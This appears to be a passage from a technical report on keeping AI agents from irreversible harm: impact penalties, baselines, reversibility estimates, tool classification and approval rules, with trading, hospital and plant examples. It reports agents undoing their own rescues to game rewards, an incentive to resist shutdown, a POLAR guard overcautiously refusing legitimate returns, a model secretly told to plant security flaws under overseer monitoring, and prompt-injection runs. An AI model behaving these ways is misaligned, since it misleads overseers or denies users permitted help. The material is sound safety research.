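F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to complete that task from the current state, and N_i(b) is the number from the baseline state. E is the average over chance outcomes. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the agent gains nothing by making a later task easier than it would have been by default.

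Plain reversibility is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the start. When each action has only one possible outcome, the future tasks bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the tank, with λ at 1, γ very close to 1 and all five levels equally likely as the next goal, the final bonus is about 0.8 after one opening and 0.2 after four.

### Compared with what?

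All these formulas need a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can lead to a penalty for a helpful action or no penalty for a harmful one. Researchers have mainly used three baselines.

The starting-state baseline compares the current state with the state when the agent was switched on. This works if the agent is the only thing that changes the environment. In a gridworld where a customer was about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer's eating it would have been an irreversible change.

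The inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened had the agent never acted. It stops the interference with the sushi but can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. An intact vase counted as a deviation because the vase would have broken by default, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

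The stepwise inaction baseline, from Turner and colleagues, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The penalty for each change applies only once, so the agent has no incentive to undo a rescue. To catch delayed effects, the method simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing after the action.

The table applies the three baselines to the three sectors, where much changes without the agent.

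| Baseline | A market moves by itself | An untreated patient worsens | An unattended reactor drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Can reward trades that hold a price in place | Can penalise a cure, because the patient cannot return to the earlier state | Encourages a steady temperature, but penalises finishing the batch |
| Inaction since the start | Requires prices that nobody can know once the agent has traded | Can excuse a fatal overdose if the patient would have died anyway | Can excuse wrecking a reactor that would have burst anyway |
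| Stepwise inaction | Accepts a mistaken purchase as normal once made, so gives no reason to sell | Accepts a wrong infusion as normal once it is running | Accepts an open feed valve as normal once it is open |

The size of the penalty depends on the measure as well as the baseline. If a patient with septic shock would die without treatment, saving them greatly changes what can happen next. Attainable utility with either inaction baseline may therefore penalise the rescue heavily, while relative reachability counts only the options that the treatment closes off.

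The problem in the bottom row comes from an example in the 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the open door is the default, so closing it does not reduce the penalty. An agent that had sent ten times too much feed into a reactor would likewise have no incentive from the penalty to close the valve.

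Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start, which allows offsetting, and letting the task reward protect the effects that people want. The agent with the vase would receive reward for as long as the vase stayed intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm. An agent that still receives reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

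Doing nothing is unsafe in any task that needs continuous control, such as driving on a motorway. A better default for a plant agent might be to let the existing controller hold its last approved setpoint, and for a clinical agent, to continue the care plan already in force. Someone who knows the process has to choose that default, and it may stop being safe when conditions change.

### Learning what can be undone

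The exact formulas need a complete map of which states lead to which. Nobody has one for a working plant, so researchers have also trained agents to estimate reversibility from experience.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to restore the starting state. Before each action, the agent estimated how likely the reset policy was to succeed afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the agent skipped the action and began the reset. In a small gridworld, raising the minimum estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, without adding steps to the task. In a simulation of a robot pushing a puck, the method needed half as many of these resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward.

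Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any plan, of returning to the original state within a given number of steps. This is hard to calculate directly, so they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change between the observations is probably irreversible. One version of their agent received a penalty for such changes but could still make them if the reward was high enough. Another version rejected the action and picked a different one.

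The order of events can also reflect habit. If a clinical agent always orders a blood test before an antibiotic, the network may classify the reverse order as impossible. The method partly avoids this by assuming that the agent keeps changing its behaviour and acts somewhat at random, but a hospital would not want random drug orders. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) identifies another flaw. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach lies still, so the sequence looks the same forwards and backwards, as it would for an object resting safely on the table.

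*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the network with a count of how often the agent actually returned to a state within a set number of steps. It also adds a rollback that puts the agent back where it was whenever a step looks much worse than expected. In a simple cliff-walking game, the combination reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the rollback was the critical part. A game can always provide that rollback, but a hospital cannot return a patient to the moment before an injection.

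Shaik and Venkataraman tested what happens when no such reset is available. They built simulated tasks with a setting that controls how hard mistakes are to recover from, and used saved copies of each simulation to check whether recovery was possible. If each step has a probability ε of entering an unrecoverable state, the probability of having avoided one after t steps is (1 − ε)^t. When ε is 0.001, that probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

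They also tested a "shield" that took over when a learned estimate of recoverability fell too low. In a navigation task with the dial at a quarter of its range, the shield cut the share of runs that ended permanently trapped from 63% to zero. At three-quarters, it cut the share only from 89% to 88%. Detecting risk may not be enough, as a test with a robot arm pushing a cube near a table edge showed. With the dial at 0.8, the detector almost always gave a higher risk score to a case that led to a fall than to one that did not. Yet 95% of runs ended with the cube on the floor, with or without the shield, because the arm could not reach round to stop it. Even a shield given perfect information about which states were recoverable did no better. The owners of T2 may likewise have had no way to recover once they learned of the cooling problem.

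The researchers suggest using the detector to call for human help when recovery is impossible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) had already trained a reversibility classifier for this purpose. The call is useful only if it comes while a person can still act.

### Calibrating caution from observed failures

None of the measures so far includes a rule for setting λ. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual method, lowering λ until the agent starts to work, can take the agent straight from inaction to harm.

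Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is running. Their method adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. A main agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U(a). A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, then score each action too. One of the proposals is a cautious baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a person. The system picks the action with the highest value of

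U(a) − λ × Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

where q_i(a) is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to predict the distant future or agree on the best action. An action becomes costly when their scores for it differ from their scores for the cautious one. This includes differences in its favour, so an action that every overseer considers better than the baseline also pays a penalty.

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 and updates the weight:

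new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The operator chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen safe actions cancel out one failure.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / n

where λ_safe is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline action. If λ_safe is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/n. After 300 actions, the guarantee for a 5% target is therefore an average loss of at most 8.7%, and after 10,000 actions it is 5.1%. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen. But it assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other action receives some penalty, and that the system sees each loss.

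#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, without knowing what kind of flaw to look for. The least thorough solution, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline.

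| Setting | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate stayed close to the target, but with the target set at 5%, the system kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the thorough solutions could add. The guarantee limits the failure rate however good or bad the overseers are. If they can't tell good actions from bad ones, the system meets its target mostly by choosing the baseline.

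The second experiment used text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, the agent committed avoidable violations on 21.5% of steps without oversight and 12.7% with a target of 15%, for about the same reward. With the strictest target, 5%, the rate was 6.2%, still above the target, probably because 100 steps were too few for the extra term to fade.

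#### Rare and unnoticed failures

Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. For an agent that places 1,000 drug orders a day, even a 1% target allows ten harmful orders daily. The method gives no special protection against an order that sends vincristine into the spinal fluid. A long run of safe actions also lowers λ, even if a rare failure is still to come, as it was at T2.

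Detection lag also weakens the guarantee. If the system learns of a loss up to D actions late, the bound after n actions grows by D/n. In a hospital that discovers errors up to 200 orders late, this adds 20 percentage points after 1,000 orders and two after 10,000.

Unnoticed errors are worse, because the system counts them as safe and becomes less cautious. In simulated resuscitations by Appelbaum and colleagues, staff noticed only two of 52 errors. If a hospital noticed errors at that rate, a system that held noticed errors to 1% of orders could allow a true error rate of 26%.

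### Objections to the scores

Relative reachability distinguishes a small loss of options from a large one, but it does not measure harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ does not help, because the penalty would still measure mass rather than toxicity. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about. That would help, but the designer would again have to list what matters, which the general penalty was meant to avoid.

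Naiff and Goel (2023) offer a partial reply in *Low-impact agency*. They argue that people may agree more easily on which actions have a large impact than on which are good, and that an unsure designer can overestimate an action's impact, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe. This is reasonable for a trading agent that can wait, but when an agent orders treatment for sepsis, too much caution is also dangerous.

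The scores also depend on what the designer includes in a state. If the state of a trading account includes its exact cash balance, almost every trade is irreversible, because buying and selling again costs at least a few cents. If it includes only the shares held, Knight's trades were reversible, since the firm could sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold. Neither description captures a compensable action, because that requires measuring how much the action costs to undo. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that discounted reachability counts the time needed to return to a state but not the cost, and suggest adding a term for the cost.

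Auxiliary goals raise the same problem. In the tank example, suppose an attainable goal is worth 1 and an unattainable one 0. If the only auxiliary goal is an empty tank, opening the valve incurs no penalty, because the goal remains attainable. Adding the goal of a full tank produces a penalty. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects in a tiny gridworld, since most goals become harder to achieve when an agent damages its surroundings. But in a hospital, five random goals might all be unrelated to a patient's allergy.

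The exact methods need so much computation that they are limited to small problems. Relative reachability compares every pair of states. A unit with ten valves, each with ten possible positions, has 10 billion states and about 10²⁰ pairs, even without counting temperature or pressure. Attainable utility needs only one set of estimates per goal, and a neural network can approximate the future tasks bonus. In a 2020 puzzle with two boxes, the exact future tasks agent caused no side effects, the approximate one caused 0.53 per attempt, and plain reversibility caused two. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, the approximate one caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, and plain reversibility caused three.

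The agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world, which may be wrong. At Texas City, even a correct formula would have scored the overfull tower as nearly normal, because the level reading was false. Naiff and Goel found little research on how impact measures behave when the agent's model is wrong or changes. In markets, one order can alter the prices that follow, and if the measure counts every such difference, the agent may never trade. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of a single predicted course of events, but they knew of no working method that did so.

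### What carries over to real systems

All of these experiments took place in simulations, games or software tests, so there is no evidence that any of the measures would have reduced losses in live markets, patient care or working plants. Overman and Bayati proved their guarantee, so it applies wherever its assumptions hold, but a hospital would first have to find a baseline action that never harms a patient.

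Someone reviewing an agent's permissions can use some of this reasoning without the formulas. They can ask which corrective actions would remain after a mistake and whether the agent could restore the previous state. They should also write down what would happen without the agent, since "no action" could mean a controller holding a safe temperature or a patient going without antibiotics.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask a person, which avoids trading impact against reward in a single number. They also recommend testing a trading agent on historical data and deliberately extreme inputs. But historical prices do not react to the agent's orders, so tests on historical data can make a large position look easier to sell than it would be.

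A designer of software tools may not need a list of states, because a program can search for a sequence of tool calls that reverses a given call.

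## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

A program can find the calls that reverse an action only if someone has recorded what each tool does and what undoes it. A person setting an agent's permissions needs the same record.

### Building the list

1. List every tool the agent can call, including any that came with a software package and that nobody expects it to use.
2. State what each form of the tool's arguments does. The same database tool may read a table or delete it, depending on the command.
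3. Name the step that restores the earlier state. If there is none, name the step that compensates for the action and the loss that remains.
4. Record who may take that step, and until when.
5. When unsure, assign the worst class that could apply.

Someone should test each undo step before relying on it. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

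For tools that other companies run, the list should also record how the agent can check whether a call took effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe what can go wrong when a payment request gets no reply. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may pay twice. If it issues a refund, it may refund a payment that never happened. Similarly, an agent that tries to offset a share purchase that never executed will sell shares the firm doesn't own.

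### The five Reversibility Classes

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published a common format for such lists, called Reversibility Classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
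| R2, compensable | A known second action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

R1, R2 and R4 correspond closely to reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 mainly covers actions that a person might be able to undo but the agent cannot. It also includes changes to access rights and to the physical state of equipment, even when they are easy to undo. Under the suggested defaults, a plant operator would therefore have to approve every valve movement. An organisation can lower an action's class if it documents the reason, unless the action discloses information to outsiders.

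Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or no rule covers it, the starting class stands, and a tool with no usable information gets R4. A rule should describe a form known to be safe, because a search for dangerous words can miss a dangerous action. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

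Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, with help from AI. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4, the top class. The tools are for general software jobs such as editing files and managing databases, and none of the experiments involved a trading desk, a hospital or a plant.

### The hints that tools already carry

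The 536 tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a host, the application that runs the model, calls them. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What "yes" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
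| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool reaches outside systems or people | Yes |

The assumptions are cautious, but the hints leave out most of the information needed for the list. Trofimov and Novikov note that none of them covers compensation or a way to check the outcome of a call. A tool that buys shares and one that sends cryptocurrency to a stranger could carry identical hints because both change an outside system, even though the buyer can sell the shares again.

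Waghmare and Sufi tested how much this matters by converting hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other open-world tool became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints could produce R2. Of the 481 tools with hints they could compare, 118 got a different class from the one in the draft list, 85 of them higher and 33 lower. Compared with the draft list, the hint-based classes would have removed the approval requirement for 20 tools and added one for 41.

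Many servers provide no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none, and that each server annotated either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 26% of 98,291 tools had no hints, but one publisher supplied 45% of the sample, and the share rises to 47% without it. Only 3.1% of the full sample were labeled as able to do something destructive.

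A server can also mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files. The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A cautious organisation can let any hint raise a tool's class, but accept a hint that lowers it only from a server the organisation runs or has checked.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits. In 39 of them, a destructive hint made no difference to whether the software asked for approval. They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 finished applications in the group. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run by default without enforced human approval.

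If every application required approval before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But people would also have to approve many more harmless calls. Among tools that a search program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share needing approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Why the reviewer disagreed with half the labels

Sufi also reviewed 150 of the draft classes and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft. Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the check was not independent. Some of the new ratings also contained errors, so the result does not show that half the draft classes are wrong.

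The 51% also understates agreement across the whole list. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where agreement was high. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools gives a match rate of about 74%.

Of the 73 ratings that differed from the draft, 67 were higher. Only one of the 31 tools drafted as R1 kept that class, while 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. R1 is the only class in which the suggested default lets an agent change something without asking first, so a tool wrongly classed as R1 could let an agent make a hard-to-reverse change without approval. An organisation that sorts its own tools should expect the most disagreement over those it first classes as R1.

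Part of the disagreement arose because the scheme left some questions open, such as whether a notification counts as disclosure and whose ability to undo the action matters. Two people sorting a hospital's tools could disagree in the same way about a drug order that triggers a message to the ward. They should agree on such questions first, then rate the tools separately without seeing an AI's suggestions.

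### Attacks caught and approvals requested

Waghmare and Sufi next applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained an attack through hidden instructions in text that the agent read. They compared a guard based on the classes with a simple read/write rule that asks for approval before any call that changes something. Once the agent has read data, the guard also assigns R4 to calls that could send data outside, unless the operator has approved the destination.

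| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Guard based on the classes | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard stopped the 11 additional attack actions only because the researchers treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out. When they counted such visits as ordinary reading, the guard also stopped 18. The 29 cases include only those in which the researchers could identify the attacker's action, so the guard would not necessarily stop every attack.

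With the guard, the number of approval requests stayed at about 1.6 per run. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay does not show whether a person would have refused the attacks.

### POLAR's search for a way back

Reversibility Classes rely on a person to name the undo step. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for a sequence of undo steps before the agent acts. A person first uses five types of relation to describe each tool that changes something.

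| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the effect, leaving a named loss such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nothing can replace | 0 |
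| External side effect | The tool sends something out or hands the case to a person | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the description, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, and the loss ranges from 0 to just below 1. If w is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, a compensating step scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

POLAR starts with the last of the agent's proposed calls and works backwards, looking up the available undo steps for each one. It checks any conditions against current records, such as the state of a reservation. A sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

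score = lowest score of any step in the sequence

If the score is below 0.80, or no complete sequence exists, POLAR refuses the call.

Suppose undoing three calls takes one step whose condition holds, which scores 0.99, and two compensating steps, which score 0.855 and 0.81. All three scores appear in the study. The sequence scores 0.81, the lowest of the three, so POLAR narrowly allows it. If the sequence also included emailing the customer a voucher, that call would score 0, and so would the whole sequence.

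The score does not depend on the number of steps, so a hundred compensating steps that each score 0.81 still pass together, even though their losses could add up to a large sum, as Knight's did. POLAR adds up the losses but uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed. The score rests on a person's estimates, and POLAR does not try out the undo sequence, so the score is not a probability that recovery will work.

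Under the instructions for describing a new tool, a person answers questions ordered from the most reversible relation to the least and stops at the first match. If a tool updates a record and also emails the customer, the person might describe it as having an exact inverse and overlook the email. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of classifying a call by its worst effect is safer.

#### What the reward figures can show

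Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, the rewards of those two fell by more than half.

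A plausible reason is that POLAR classed returns and exchanges as external side effects and refused them, even though customers can legitimately ask for both. Such refusals block more correct calls when a model's calls are already mostly correct. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of the six, so they might gain even less from POLAR.

Reward measures how well the agent did the simulated task, so it is a poor measure of prevented harm. A refusal can raise the reward without preventing anything serious, and preventing a serious mistake may raise it no more than preventing a trivial one. Nobody labelled the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or legitimate, so the number of correct refusals is unknown.

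The search itself may not explain the gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that allowed only exact inverses. The airline had none, so POLAR blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

### The reversibility ratio of a task

Once someone has sorted the tools, a single number can summarise them. Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio of a task as

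ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

If an agent has twelve tools, of which six only read, three are reversible, two are compensable and one is irreversible, the share that only read or are reversible (ρ) is 9/12, or 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that in n calls the agent will on average take at least (1 − ρ) × n compensable or irreversible actions. For 20 calls, that would be at least five.

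This inference works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine tools for reading prices and one for transferring money has a ratio of 0.9, but most of its actions could still be transfers. The ratio also rises when someone adds read-only tools, even though the other tools are no safer. Adding twelve read-only tools would raise the ratio for the agent in the earlier example to 0.875.

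The ratio is more useful for comparing two versions of the same toolset. Adding a function that cancels an order before anyone acts on it can turn a compensable tool into a reversible one, and the resulting rise in the ratio reflects a real improvement. To estimate how often an agent will do something that is hard to undo, its operator should count calls in the logs.

### Nine actions in three sectors

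The table below sorts trading, clinical and plant actions into the five classes for an agent that can cancel its own orders, sell what it has bought and restore a setpoint it has changed.

| Action | Class | Undo route | Undo window | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue a share order with the broker overnight | R1 | Cancel the order | Until the broker sends it to the exchange | The agent or the customer |
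| Buy 1,000 shares in a heavily traded company | R2 | Sell them | No deadline, but the possible loss grows with time | The agent or the firm |
| Send cryptocurrency to a stranger's wallet | R4 | None the sender controls | None | Only the recipient, if willing |
| Order tablets for a hospital patient | R1 | Cancel the order | Until the pharmacy starts preparing them | The agent, a doctor or a pharmacist |
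| Renew a 30-day prescription at an outside pharmacy | R3 | Stop the pharmacy from dispensing it, or tell the patient to stop | Until the patient takes each tablet | The prescriber, the pharmacist or the patient |
| Give morphine through a pump | R3 on a monitored ward, R4 elsewhere | Stop the pump, give the antidote and support breathing | Minutes | A nurse or doctor |
| Change a temperature setpoint by 0.5°C in normal running | R2, if the plant has documented why it is not R3 | Restore the old value | While the process stays in its normal range | The agent or an operator |
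| Shut down a unit | R3 | Restart it | Often no fixed limit, but only hours for a smelter | Operators |
| Cut the cooling to a reactor close to a runaway | R4 | Full cooling or venting, if it still works | What remains of the process safety time | Operators or an automatic safety system, and perhaps nobody |

The suggested default for R3 would be too strict for some devices that already work well. An insulin pump cannot offset its own overdose, so someone would have to approve each of its automatic adjustments. Severity, error rate and the consequences of delay can justify a permission other than the class default.

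#### When one tool needs several classes

A tool for placing share orders might have these rules, checked in order:

1. A simulated order is R0.
2. An order that the broker holds until the next morning is R1.
3. An order for at most 1% of a listed company's average daily trading is R2.
4. Any other order is R4.

The second rule makes sense only if someone checks the queue before the market opens. Under the third rule, the limit for a company that trades 2 million shares a day is 20,000 shares, so the mistaken order for 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 would still be R2. That class is correct, but only a separate check on order size would reveal the mistake. The third rule should also count orders the agent has already placed, or a faulty agent could repeat a small order thousands of times, as Knight's router did.

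A drug order's class depends on the drug and on what happens after the order is placed. An order for morphine is R1 while it waits for a pharmacist to check it. If the same tool can start a pump directly, the morphine reaches the patient at once and the order is R3 or R4. A hospital that removes the pharmacist's check to save time therefore changes the tool's class, even though the software is the same.

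Plant state is harder to include because the call often omits it. A rule that uses only the arguments of a cooling command cannot distinguish a cold vessel from a hot one, so it must treat every vessel as hot. To use a lower class safely, the program also needs live readings from the plant, much as POLAR checks its conditions against current records.

Those readings can be wrong. At Texas City, a rule that allowed more feed while the displayed level was below nine feet would have kept allowing it as the tower overfilled. A second condition requiring outflow to roughly match inflow would have stopped the feed.

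## Setting how much an agent may do alone

Two actions in the same reversibility class can warrant different permission levels. Interrupting an operator to approve every small setpoint change may do more harm than the mistakes it prevents, even if each change takes hours to reverse. Choosing a level requires comparing the harm from asking a person with the loss that asking is likely to prevent.

### Why waiting can be worth its cost

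Economists worked out the case for caution before irreversible choices while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future value was uncertain. They found that keeping an option open has a value of its own when information is still to come. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

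Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming now or decide later. In this invented example, there is a one in two chance that the forest contains something valuable, such as a plant that yields a new drug.

| Choice | Value now | Value later | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Commit to keeping it | 20 | 200 or 20, equally likely | 130 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 | 200 if the forest is valuable, otherwise 100 from clearing it | 170 |

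An owner who compares only the first two choices clears the forest. Waiting is better because the owner will know more later and can still choose either option. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, which works through a similar example, calls the gain from waiting quasi-option value. Here it is 170 − 150 = 20. The comparison uses only averages, so the result doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

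Economists use the term in different ways. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, applies it to the value of learning for someone who has already kept the forest, which is 170 − 130 = 40 in this example. He distinguishes this from the net value of keeping the forest when learning is possible, which is 20. The net value is the right one to use when setting a permission because it subtracts what the owner gives up by not acting now.

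A confirmation step is a short wait of this kind. While a token transfer is queued, the firm can still send it or drop it, and the reviewer supplies the missing information. The wait helps only if the reviewer learns something. In the forest example, an owner who waits without learning anything expects 130, which is worse than clearing at once. A reviewer who sees only the words "approve transfer?" also learns little from the wait.

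Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the warming that happens during a delay is also irreversible. The same problem arises over minutes or hours with a patient in septic shock or a reactor close to a runaway. Any rule about when an agent should ask for approval therefore has to account for the harm a delay could cause.

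### A rule for when to ask

The rule needs six estimates for each kind of action:

- p is the probability that the action the agent proposes is wrong.
- L is the loss from a wrong action if nobody corrects it.
- q is the chance that someone notices the mistake within the undo window.
- r is the share of the loss they can then recover.
- h is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches beforehand.
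- c is the cost of one review, including the cost of delay.

If the agent acts alone, the average loss per action is p × L × (1 − qr). A reviewer prevents a share h of that loss but costs c every time, whether the action was right or wrong. Confirmation therefore pays when

h × p × L × (1 − qr) > c

Reversibility affects the rule only through the product qr. An action that can be fully undone has an r of 1, but if nobody notices the mistake in time, q is 0 and the loss is the same as for an irreversible action.

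Robotics researchers have reached a similar rule. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either carry out the repair its diagnosis suggests or first ask a person one question. With the study's example costs, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

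The robot should stop asking once its accuracy reaches 82% if the penalty for each question is 1, 59% if it is 3 and 24% if it is 6. At a penalty of 10, it should never ask. These thresholds apply to the robot's own accuracy, not the best that any system could achieve. Similarly, a hospital can't take p from another model's benchmark score.

### Four worked cases

All the numbers below are illustrative, and h is 0.5 throughout, so the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions.

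| Action | p | L | qr | c | Average loss if the agent acts alone | Loss a review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small share order | 0.01 | $500 | 0.9 | $2 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Token transfer | 0.01 | $10,000 | 0 | $2 | $100 | $50 |
| Concentrated potassium order | 0.001 | $5 million | 0.1 | $5 | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| Small setpoint change | 0.01 | $20,000 | 0.95 | $200 | $10 | $5 |

The agent should place the small share order and make the small setpoint change without review. Reviewing the order costs $2, and even a perfect reviewer would save only 50 cents on average. Reviewing the setpoint change is expensive because an operator has to stop other work while the process runs less efficiently, and even a perfect reviewer would save only $10.

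That answer holds only during normal operation. Close to a runaway, the loss might be $2 million, with no chance of recovery. A review would then prevent an average loss of $10,000, if the reviewer answered in time.

The token transfer needs confirmation, because a $2 review prevents $50 of expected loss. The reviewer misses half of the mistakes, so another $50 of expected loss remains. That is 0.5% of the amount sent, which may be acceptable to a business that earns more than that on each transfer.

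Potassium is different. Hospitals give it in diluted form to patients whose blood level is low, but a concentrated dose injected quickly into a vein can stop the heart. Confirmation easily pays for itself, yet it still leaves an average loss of $2,250 per order. The hospital therefore needs a second test, of whether it can accept what remains:

remaining loss = (1 − h) × p × L × (1 − qr)

Saving a doctor a few minutes is worth far less than $2,250. The hospital could let the agent only propose the order, but this helps only if the doctor works out the dose independently. A doctor who copies the agent's figure into the order form is only reviewing the agent's order. It would be safer to remove the concentrated form from the agent's tools and let it order only ready-diluted bags, which lowers L itself.

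### Estimating the inputs

The best source for p is a supervised trial that counts the agent's wrong proposals before anyone corrects them. If there are no errors in n actions, p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred flawless orders therefore support an upper limit of about 1% on p, but not the 0.1% in the potassium case.

An organisation can estimate a range for L from incident records and insurance claims. The figure it uses should be an average over all outcomes of a wrong action, including rare severe ones. Someone has to choose a value for injuries and deaths, and the organisation should record who chose it. To estimate q, the organisation can plant harmless errors in a test system, time how long staff take to notice them and compare those times with the undo window. It can estimate r by rehearsing the undo procedure.

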